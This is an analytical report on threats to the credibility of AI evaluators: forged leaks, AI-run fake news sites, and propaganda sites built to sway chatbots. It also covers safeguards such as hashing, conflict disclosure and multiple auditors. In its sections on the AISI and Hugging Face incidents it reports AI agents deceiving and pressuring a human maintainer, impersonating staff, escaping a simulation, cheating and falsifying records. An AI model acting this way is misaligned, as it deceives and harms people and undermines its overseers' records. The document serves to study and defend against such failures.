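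Disagreement with other datasets was the strongest sign of tampering, followed by abnormal numbers. Both signs depend on the attacker being careless or working alone. An attacker who planted several matching datasets, or bought downloads and recommendations, might defeat some of the checks. The experiment used only one false version at a time, so it did not test the effect of several matching datasets.

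### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looked like an American think tank, published 124 reports on Israel and the Palestinians in nine days. The New York company Piro had built its website for the Israeli government. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) reports that the institute had no named staff or address and apparently no legal existence.

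The site's design suggests it was aimed at AI assistants. All but one of the headlines began with a question that someone might type into a chatbot. The site also carried a file telling AI systems how to read it, which came unchanged from a company that helps businesses get chatbots to cite them. Piro advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). Piro's filed agreement does not mention influencing AI, and its co-founder describes the work as countering misinformation with accurate, sourced facts.

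The reports cited real sources, including the World Bank and Amnesty International, but framed them to blunt criticism of Israel. Where human rights organisations had concluded that Israel was committing genocide or apartheid, the reports noted that no court had reached that verdict. One study of antisemitic Facebook comments appeared 454 times across 88 reports, some on topics such as land registration. Fact-checkers looking for an invented document could therefore miss the problem, just as they could miss a true but selective accusation.

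Piro's contract was worth $1 million, or about $8,000 per report if it paid for nothing else. The operation's speed was more unusual than its cost. The site published 73 reports, almost 354,000 words, in two days. Reading all 124 reports at 250 words a minute would take 37 hours, close to the 40 hours that the investigators in the example have for a whole case.

Reporters exposed the site eight days after its first report, whereas the Burke Institute lasted 18 months. Piro had declared its work to the US Justice Department, as the law on foreign agents requires, and each page had a small disclosure at the bottom. An operation that ignored the law would not have left these records.

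It is too early to know how much the institute changed chatbots' answers. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT about the institute's research, the chatbot linked to four reports but warned of a controversy over who funded it. The institute's site was not yet in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use as training data. Seven sites from the firm behind a related campaign, however, appeared 294 times in the archive's July index. That campaign's strategists had built nine websites and tested which content a simulated AI platform would pick up, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026).

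ChatGPT could warn its users because journalists had already written about the Hanover Institute. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propagandists exploit subjects with little reliable information online. The auditor of a hospital's sepsis system is probably such a subject. A sham institute could publish a dozen sober reports questioning the auditor's independence, and those reports might be most of what an AI assistant finds when the hospital's purchasing officer asks about the auditor.

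## AI evaluators as targets

The hospital's auditor is hypothetical, but a few real organisations already test the most capable AI systems. AI companies decide what the testers may see, and American lawmakers may soon give the testers' verdicts legal force.

### Who tests AI systems, and who pays

METR is a nonprofit, funded by donations, that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It takes no money from AI companies and declines donations from people who work at the leading ones, but it uses the companies' models free of charge. In the summer of 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it used free credits worth about $400,000. Donors committed about $71 million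 to METR in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

Governments also run evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, which both test advanced models. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. According to its *Funders* page, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Other evaluators include Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which work with OpenAI, and SecureBio and Accenture, which work with Anthropic.

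Outside AI evaluators all depend on developers for access to anything unreleased. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. It lists what Anthropic wants from evaluators, including expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

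Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

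Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Goodfire's role looks to Mowshowitz like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. If so, it would be first-party assessment under the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

### How much force the verdicts have

So far the companies have given these evaluators access voluntarily. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. California and New York already have laws on advanced AI that, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, require developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. In the European Union, the AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers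 over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, and Founders Pledge, which advises donors, expected it to be the first regulator with binding authority over them.

In June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed federal rules. Anthropic's version would make each large developer hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, according to The Decoder. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, and the government could block risky models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described how it would override state law in much more detail than it described the institutions that would do the assessing, most of which do not exist yet.

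On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully automating their own improvement, and slowing the pace of the most advanced development. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Federal legislation has largely stalled. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that could change when Democrats take over Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

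A law that let evaluators' findings hold up an AI model worth billions of dollars would make evaluators more attractive targets for false accusations. In Hidir and Zhao's model, accusers target whoever threatens them, and under such a law many more people would gain from discrediting an evaluator. The rate of false accusations against evaluators in 2025 would therefore underestimate the rate after the law passed.

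### Why they are easy to attack

METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, yet between March and early November 2026 it published at least ten assessments or investigations of Anthropic or OpenAI. These covered new models, the companies' own risk reports and the systems they use to monitor their agents. Someone who discredited METR would cast doubt on all of this work. Google and Meta would also be affected, since both took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside the participating companies might act against their developers.

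Because there are so few evaluators, they also end up checking and funding each other. After AISI had an accident during a test in July 2026, it asked METR, which it helps fund, to carry out an independent review. METR has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't remove, and it lists AISI's donation on its website. But an accuser could still call the review a favour to a donor, using only the list of donors.

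Confidentiality makes it hard to answer such a charge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and did so. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

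A forger can also fill gaps like these with invented text. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 word for word, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Suppose somebody posted a "leaked full version" with 70 more passages, including one that showed OpenAI's staff ignoring a warning. The leak would look plausible because readers would know that unpublished passages exist, and METR could not publish the real ones to disprove it.

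Outsiders can't easily judge evaluators by results either. A hospital that uses the sepsis system can count within months how many cases the system caught, but an evaluator of advanced models often estimates the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose one evaluator estimates a 1% annual risk of disaster from a model and another estimates 10%. A year without a disaster favors the first estimate by a factor of only 1.1, because the first evaluator gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%. Ten such years with the same forecasts favor it by a factor of only 2.6. An evaluator can therefore be badly wrong for a long time without anyone noticing, and an excellent one can't use its track record to prove its skill.

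### Weaknesses that are real

The best-known lapse by an AI evaluator is Epoch AI's late disclosure that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose the funding until late December, when OpenAI announced a striking score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI earlier. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems, but had promised not to train on them.

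Nothing in this episode shows that the problems were bad or the score false. But a tie to a funder can do harm on its own, as the consulting fee did in Barnes and colleagues' experiments. By keeping quiet, Epoch also weakened its later denials, since it had shown it would sign a contract that hid a funder. It now publishes the names of donors who give $70,000 or more.

AISI had a more alarming accident in late July 2026, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents based on several models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out what the models could do at their most capable. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

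In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and invented several online identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code. Like Scott Shambaugh, the reviewer was a validator whom an AI agent pressured with fabrications, but this agent was part of another validator's experiment.

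AISI blamed several things. Some tasks were misconfigured, so agents believed the tasks had no legitimate solution. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it had not thought this necessary. It had last judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and was slow to revisit that judgement. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

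A hostile writer could, with almost no invention, describe all this as a government laboratory letting AI agents loose on the public. AISI would need several paragraphs to show that the description is selective, because it has to explain that most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort and that the public can't buy these models in the configurations it tested. AISI's decision to report the accident itself helps, since nobody can now claim to have uncovered it.

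In October 2026, during an evaluation that involved the firm Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events and reports that the agents reached no private data. The fault lay in another evaluator's test, but a headline about "AI agents and Epoch staff" could easily suggest that Epoch was to blame.

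The other company, Irregular, builds simulated networks for models to attack. It once gave a fictional target company a name that matched a real web domain. In a handful of runs, the models left the simulation and tried to break into the real domain, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The usual background check had missed the match because the domain was little known.

METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker got into a tool that one of its researchers had put online, stole a key to publicly available AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because its normal work uses huge amounts of computing. In May, a group that seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to unreleased models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. METR believes neither attacker saw anything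 sensitive, though a bug had left some output from confidential models within reach.

These attackers seem to have had no interest in METR's reputation. But the 2016 theft of anti-doping records began with the same trick, and METR holds information about unreleased models and incidents inside AI companies. An altered leak would give every company that had shared secrets with METR a reason to stop.

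The most serious criticism is that evaluators are too close to the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too friendly with Anthropic to be an effective check on it, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. Gyges relies partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

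METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation offers some support for this. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR takes no fee. The pressure comes from depending on companies' invitations, so donations can't remove it.

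An evaluator can lose trust by failing at a job it never claimed to do. METR has not always claimed the role that others now give it. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. When Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, he is therefore partly responsible for the gap between the oversight he describes and what evaluators do.

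### Attacks on critics of the industry

The clearest examples of AI-assisted attacks in this field have targeted people who campaign for AI regulation, and only one of the cases below concerns an evaluator. The cases still show who has the motive for such attacks and what the tools can do.

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from Michael Chen, a purported reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus. Tom's Hardware reports that the email struck Calvin as slightly off, with loaded questions and an offer of a written interview only. He passed it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches the AI industry. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) found no trace of a reporter by that name at Acutus and concluded that Chen was almost certainly a bot.

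Acutus had published 94 articles since the end of December 2025, without bylines or named editors. An AI-text detector classed 69% of them as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also had better evidence. The site's code, which anyone could read in a browser, contained a button for generating a draft story and a box for questions an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site's records showed that the whole review of a typical article took 44 seconds. An automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and the site had published them anyway.

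At least one real expert, a Harvard Business School professor, had given Acutus quotes believing that independent journalists had written to him. About 15% of the articles were about AI, and many of those were hostile to its critics. One was about John Sherman, a safety campaigner who had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. Acutus listed the clients of his unrelated video business and said it had asked each of them whether they planned to keep working with him.

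The same method could be used to attack an auditor. Software posing as a journalist could write to all of the hospital auditor's clients in an afternoon and ask whether they had heard the allegations. Some would drop the auditor to avoid being named in an article, even if they did not believe the allegations.

It is less certain who was behind Acutus. Johnston links it to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes AI regulation. Much of the PAC's money comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Johnston infers this link in several steps. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus, had written or reposted two of them. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.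 Landymore, writing in Futurism, calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial.

In a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform, that an outside vendor seemed to have used it, and that it had dropped the vendor. The statement confirms part of Johnston's account, because someone working for the super PAC did use Acutus. It doesn't establish that the super PAC ordered any article, let alone that OpenAI did. OpenAI says that it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, that it has given them no funding or other support, and that Brockman's donations are personal. But Obsolete also reports that in June the director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, which OpenAI continued to deny.

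Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) points out that overlapping super PACs, consultants and public relations firms work together but stay separate enough for any of them to disown the others. It also acknowledges that the people distancing themselves may be telling the truth. In the terms of the earlier model, a network like this gives a guilty sponsor most of the liar's dividend without anyone having to call the evidence fake.

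Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides of the argument. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them. Two weeks before an attack on Altman, it replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. It also compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects. People linked to the super PAC had blamed rhetoric like this for the attack.

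The "John Doomer" account presents an invented critic who behaves badly, to make readers think worse of critics as a group. Unusually for fabricated material, it neither accuses a real person nor forges anyone's words, so nobody in particular can sue or issue a denial. An attacker could do the same to evaluators by inventing an anonymous "AI auditor" who brags online about passing whatever the client sends. This supposed insider could also claim that "everyone in this business lets the client edit the draft."

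### An article against METR

The only attack on an AI evaluator covered in this report used none of the fabrication methods described earlier. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (21 September 2026) argues that people who once policed speech on social media are now moving into AI safety. It describes METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator. Its opening summary criticises METR on two grounds, that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half of its money from the US government.

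It contains no invented documents, and readers can check many of its claims against the sources it links, but its inferences are faulty. A view on immigration has no bearing on whether METR measured a model correctly, and collaborating with a government-funded organisation doesn't make METR an arm of the government. Like the photograph of the auditor's director at dinner with a fraudster, the argument relies on guilt by association.

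Telling conservative readers that METR's chief executive favours open borders could still reduce their trust in METR, as *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal.

The part of the argument that deserves an answer describes a loop in which safety organisations publish alarming findings, the alarm strengthens demands for more evaluators, and the evaluators gain power. Evaluators do gain when the public worries about AI, much as an audit firm gains from stricter accounting rules. METR's funding rules address the temptation to please AI companies, but do little about the temptation to alarm the public. Only five days earlier, Gyges had published an article complaining that METR is too close to Anthropic. One critic suspects METR of leaning towards alarm and the other towards reassurance, so each charge counts slightly against the other. A reader who remembers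 only that two articles questioned METR's independence would wrongly count them as two pieces of evidence for the same thing.

None of these campaigns depended on a forged document or recording. Acutus came closest, with an invented reporter and unnamed Senate staffers who always seemed to agree with the article. The sponsors may not have needed a forgery. A forged recording invites forensic examination, but an examiner has nothing to test in an unsigned article or a list of associations.

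### When the auditor is an AI system

Automated auditors, AI systems that do part or all of an audit, already do much of the reading. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading to search its 122 runs for other misbehaviour.

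The Hugging Face investigation relied on AI even more. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Three people worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They had to delegate much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents", and they warn that their classifier had particular trouble telling two kinds of cheating apart. An accuser could quote their description of the agents against them without fabricating anything, but they would have been worse auditors if they had left it out.

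Fabricating evidence against an automated auditor is even easier than against a person, because the auditor's words are plain text and a forger doesn't need a voice sample. Anyone can type a transcript in which the auditor writes that it will pass the sepsis system because the developer is a good customer. An odd style wouldn't give the forgery away, because genuine transcripts are odd too. One agent in the Hugging Face case wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it discovered the board. Sometimes the system under audit tampers with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale.

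The damage would also spread further. If five audit firms each certify a fifth of the sepsis systems on the market, a scandal about one human tester affects at most a fifth of the certificates, but a scandal about an AI model that all five firms use to read patient records affects every certificate. The firms can't replace the model with another copy, which would have the same training and faults, so they may have to redo years of work with a different model.

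However, an automated auditor can be rerun, whereas a human tester accused of writing "I wrote 85" can only deny it. Investigators can give the same model the same patient records 1,000 times and count how often it behaves as the transcript shows. If it never does, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%. That would refute the charge that it does this habitually, but it wouldn't prove the transcript false, because a model that misbehaves 0.3% of the time would still do so about 30 times in 10,000 audits.

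An audit firm can also measure an AI evaluator's mistakes in advance. Suppose the firm plants known faults in the records of 400 test systems and the model misses 40 of them. Its miss rate is about 10%, probably between 7% and 13%. If an accuser then publishes a transcript of the model missing a fault, buyers learn almost nothing from it, whether or not it is genuine, because they already expected the model to miss about one fault in ten. Few human auditors have a published error rate, so a single failure can look like proof of incompetence.

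Rerunning an evaluation is less useful against a charge of dishonesty, since a model might behave well whenever it detects a test. Anthropic lists a version of this problem, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, among the ways an evaluation can go wrong. Reruns also don't help when the automated auditor's independence is in doubt. If it runs on a model made by the company under audit, or by that company's main rival, people can still suspect that the maker trained it to be lenient or harsh.

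Rerunning also requires the same version of the model, with the same instructions and data, and developers regularly retire old versions. A stored log of the original run would settle the matter faster, as WADA's database did when hackers altered its records. But evaluators who handle secrets may choose settings that stop the model's provider from keeping data, as METR does with some public models. This protects the client's information but leaves the evaluator with the only record, so if somebody accuses the evaluator of changing it, nobody else has an original to compare it with.

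## Protections and how well each has been tested

An AI evaluator that holds the only copy of its logs can later prove that it has not altered them, but only if it prepares on the day of the audit. It needs a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 64 characters, and changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string, or to reconstruct a file from its string.

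### Sealing the record on the day of the audit

Suppose the hospital's auditor hashes its report and test logs the day it finishes testing the sepsis system. It publishes the hashes where it can't edit them later, such as in a newspaper notice or a register that other organisations copy. The hashes don't reveal the company's secrets or any patient's record. If somebody later posts a "leaked" report in which the system caught 61% of cases instead of the 85% in the real report, any reporter can hash the file and see that it doesn't match the published hash. The auditor can then show its own copy to an outsider, who can confirm that it matches.

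An outsider could hash every likely version of a short file until one matched the published hash, so the auditor should add a long random string to each file before hashing it. A dated hash can also reveal too much if it carries a client's name. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know when METR is evaluating an unreleased model and whose model it is, and they refer to it by a code name. An evaluator with such rules could publish only a single hash of the day's list of hashes every evening, whether or not it had finished an audit.

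Hashes work best against altered leaks. If the auditor had hashed the emails in its archive every night, the altered one among the 3,000 stolen would not match its hash. WADA could say that the hackers' files differed from its database, but the public had to take its word. If WADA had published hashes before the theft, an outside expert could have confirmed the difference. However, comparing hashes also authenticates every embarrassing email the thief left unchanged.

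Hashing its records doesn't let an auditor refute an invented private conversation. If a fake recording shows the director accepting a bribe in a bar, the auditor can prove that its archive contains no such conversation, but a real bribe wouldn't be in the archive either. A hash also doesn't prove that a record was true when it was made, since a tester who measured 61 can type 85 and hash that.

Some cameras now digitally sign each file under an open provenance standard from the C2PA coalition, so that later changes can be detected. Pfefferkorn (2025) notes in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* that these cameras are so expensive that mostly professionals use them. Signing mainly helps an accuser with genuine evidence, because a signed video is harder to dismiss as fake. It does little for a director falsely accused over a meeting that never took place, because there is no recording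 to sign.

Cryptographers have spent decades trying to break these functions, so the mathematics is well tested. The experiments on corrections did not test whether a mismatched string reassures people who have already read a damning report. They found that some of the damage remains even when people accept a correction.

### Disclosing ties before an accuser does

An auditor can keep an accuser from selectively exposing its financial ties by publishing them first. The AI Evaluator Forum, which recommends terms for agreements between evaluators and developers, has issued a standard called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the standard requires that an evaluator's pay not depend on its findings, that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, and that it be free to choose its own methods.

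Evaluators who accept these principles can still disagree about which funding to accept. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee from the organisations it works for, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees, The Decoder reports. METR accepts neither fees from AI companies nor donations from their employees.

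Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor paid equally by five developers would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need seven such clients to get below 15%. They acknowledge that the field may need a higher limit. They also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that they sign their findings personally, citing evidence that signatures improved financial audits.

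It is less clear that disclosure preserves trust. In Barnes and colleagues' experiments, a consulting fee lowered support for a scientist's claim, so an auditor that discloses one may damage its own credibility. The experiments did not compare ties that scientists disclosed themselves with ties that others exposed. Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath suggests that hiding a funder does additional harm, but one case cannot show how much. An auditor would be safer removing a financial tie than disclosing it.

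### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of removing the tie comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The changes were:

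- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Other plants paid about 24,000, often less than the measurements cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more.

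The colleges also checked a sample of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

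The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants cutting the most. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, their separate effects are unknown.

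Gujarat already had safeguards, but they had failed. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence over a false report. Some of the rules now proposed for AI auditors are similar. The regulator approved the new system in 2012 and put it in place in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

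Duflo and colleagues measured honesty, not resistance to smears, but Bayes' rule implies that an honest auditor is easier to believe when fewer of its colleagues are corrupt. Suppose a similar reform cut the share of corrupt AI auditors from 5% to 1%. With a false-accusation rate of 1%, a convincing recording should then raise the probability that an auditor is corrupt to 29% instead of 68%.

The reform would be harder to copy in AI because developers still decide which evaluators to admit, whereas the Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and therefore at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues call for alternatives to letting companies pay their auditors, and wanted progress by the end of 2026.

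### Warning people in advance

An auditor could also warn its clients that forgeries are likely. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, a general warning cut the share of viewers who condemned the official by 24 percentage points when the confession was fake and by 8 points when it was genuine. By a rough estimate, such a warning prevents more mistakes than it causes only if more than a quarter of these recordings are fake.

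In the worked example, there are 200 genuine recordings of corrupt auditors for every 10,000 auditors, so forgeries make up a quarter of all recordings when the false-accusation rate is only about 0.7%. General warnings would therefore become worthwhile while false accusations are still rare. However, the estimate comes from a few dozen viewers per version of the video, and it treats condemning an innocent auditor and excusing a guilty one as equally bad.

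Warning people that a particular video was fake helped more, but someone has to identify the forgery before people see it. Early warnings have another advantage, since corrections worked less well once people had repeatedly heard a false claim from a source they trusted, according to a 2020 study cited in *Deepfakes in Court*, an article by Gao, Pulice, Subrahmanian and others.

The auditor could instead announce that it sends results only through its register and that its testers don't discuss them in private messages. A forged chat would then look odd to the hospital, and a genuine one would be evidence that the tester broke a rule. This may be safer than a general warning because it doesn't affect people's general trust in recordings, but it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

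### A body that investigates accusations

The auditor's best defence may be logs that it cannot publish. An independent investigator could read them in confidence, use the published hashes to check that nobody has changed them since the audit, and announce a conclusion. This would help most against altered documents and invented test results. The investigator would need phone and network records to deal with a cloned voice, as the police did at Pikesville High School.

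Financial auditing has such a body. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They also suggest a public tracker showing each AI company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

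In a discouraging precedent from scientific research, the US Office of Research Integrity's published findings did not stop innocent collaborators of guilty scientists from losing citations. These collaborators had never been formally accused and cleared, so explicitly exonerating them might have worked better.

Speed matters as much as accuracy, so after a day or two the body would need to publish what it has established, such as whether a leaked file matches its hash, and mark the rest as open. It should also avoid suspending auditors while it investigates, because a suspension can drive clients away, as ChuoAoyama's did. If an accusation alone could trigger a suspension, a forger could cause that harm just by filing a complaint.

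The body would also be a validator, and an attractive target for people who want to discredit one. If it cleared an auditor, an accuser could claim that it had covered for a friend, which would be easy to believe because evaluators in the field already fund and review one another. Protecting the body would require independent funding and staff from outside the field, who would know less about AI.

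### Requiring several validators to agree

A hospital could ask three auditors to test the sepsis system. If all three must approve it, an attacker can block the purchase by discrediting any one of them. If two approvals are enough, the attacker must discredit two. Requiring all three approvals protects better against bribery, because the company would have to corrupt three auditors instead of two.

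The table uses the earlier figures: 5% of auditors are corrupt and pass everything, while honest auditors pass 10% of unsafe systems. It assumes a forger attacks every auditor after all of them have approved a system, and that each attack has a 30% chance of making the hospital disregard that auditor. It also assumes auditors make independent errors and attacks succeed or fail independently.

| Rule for approval | Auditors the attacker must discredit | Chance that the attack blocks approval | Unsafe systems approved |
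|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 1 | 30% | 14.5% |
| All three | 1 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 22% | 5.7% |
| Any one of three | 3 | 3% | 37% |

Requiring approval from any two of three auditors is better on both measures than using one auditor. Requiring all three to approve nearly eliminates unsafe approvals but more than doubles the attacker's chance of blocking approval. But if forgeries work more than half the time, the two-of-three rule becomes easier to block than a single auditor. If they work 60% of the time, the attacker would succeed against at least two of the three auditors 65% of the time.

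These results depend on the auditors being independent, which they would not be if they relied on the same AI model. Qualified evaluators are so few that hospitals may struggle to find three that share neither a model nor a funder. Brundage and colleagues want a larger pool of auditors, partly to avoid a single point of failure. An easier option is to name a replacement in advance, so that discrediting an auditor causes a delay instead of a refusal.

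### Disputed recordings in American courts

Courts have more experience than hospitals in deciding whether evidence is genuine. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it authentic, and the jury then decides. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes a draft Rule 901(c) that would require an opponent who calls an item a deepfake to support that claim with evidence first. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the party offering the item would then have to prove it more likely than not genuine. A separate proposal, Rule 707, would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert testimony.

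Neither rule is in force. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action on Rule 707 for now and promised to study it and deepfakes further (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026). The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rules were needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Any proposal the committee approved would still have to pass the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress.

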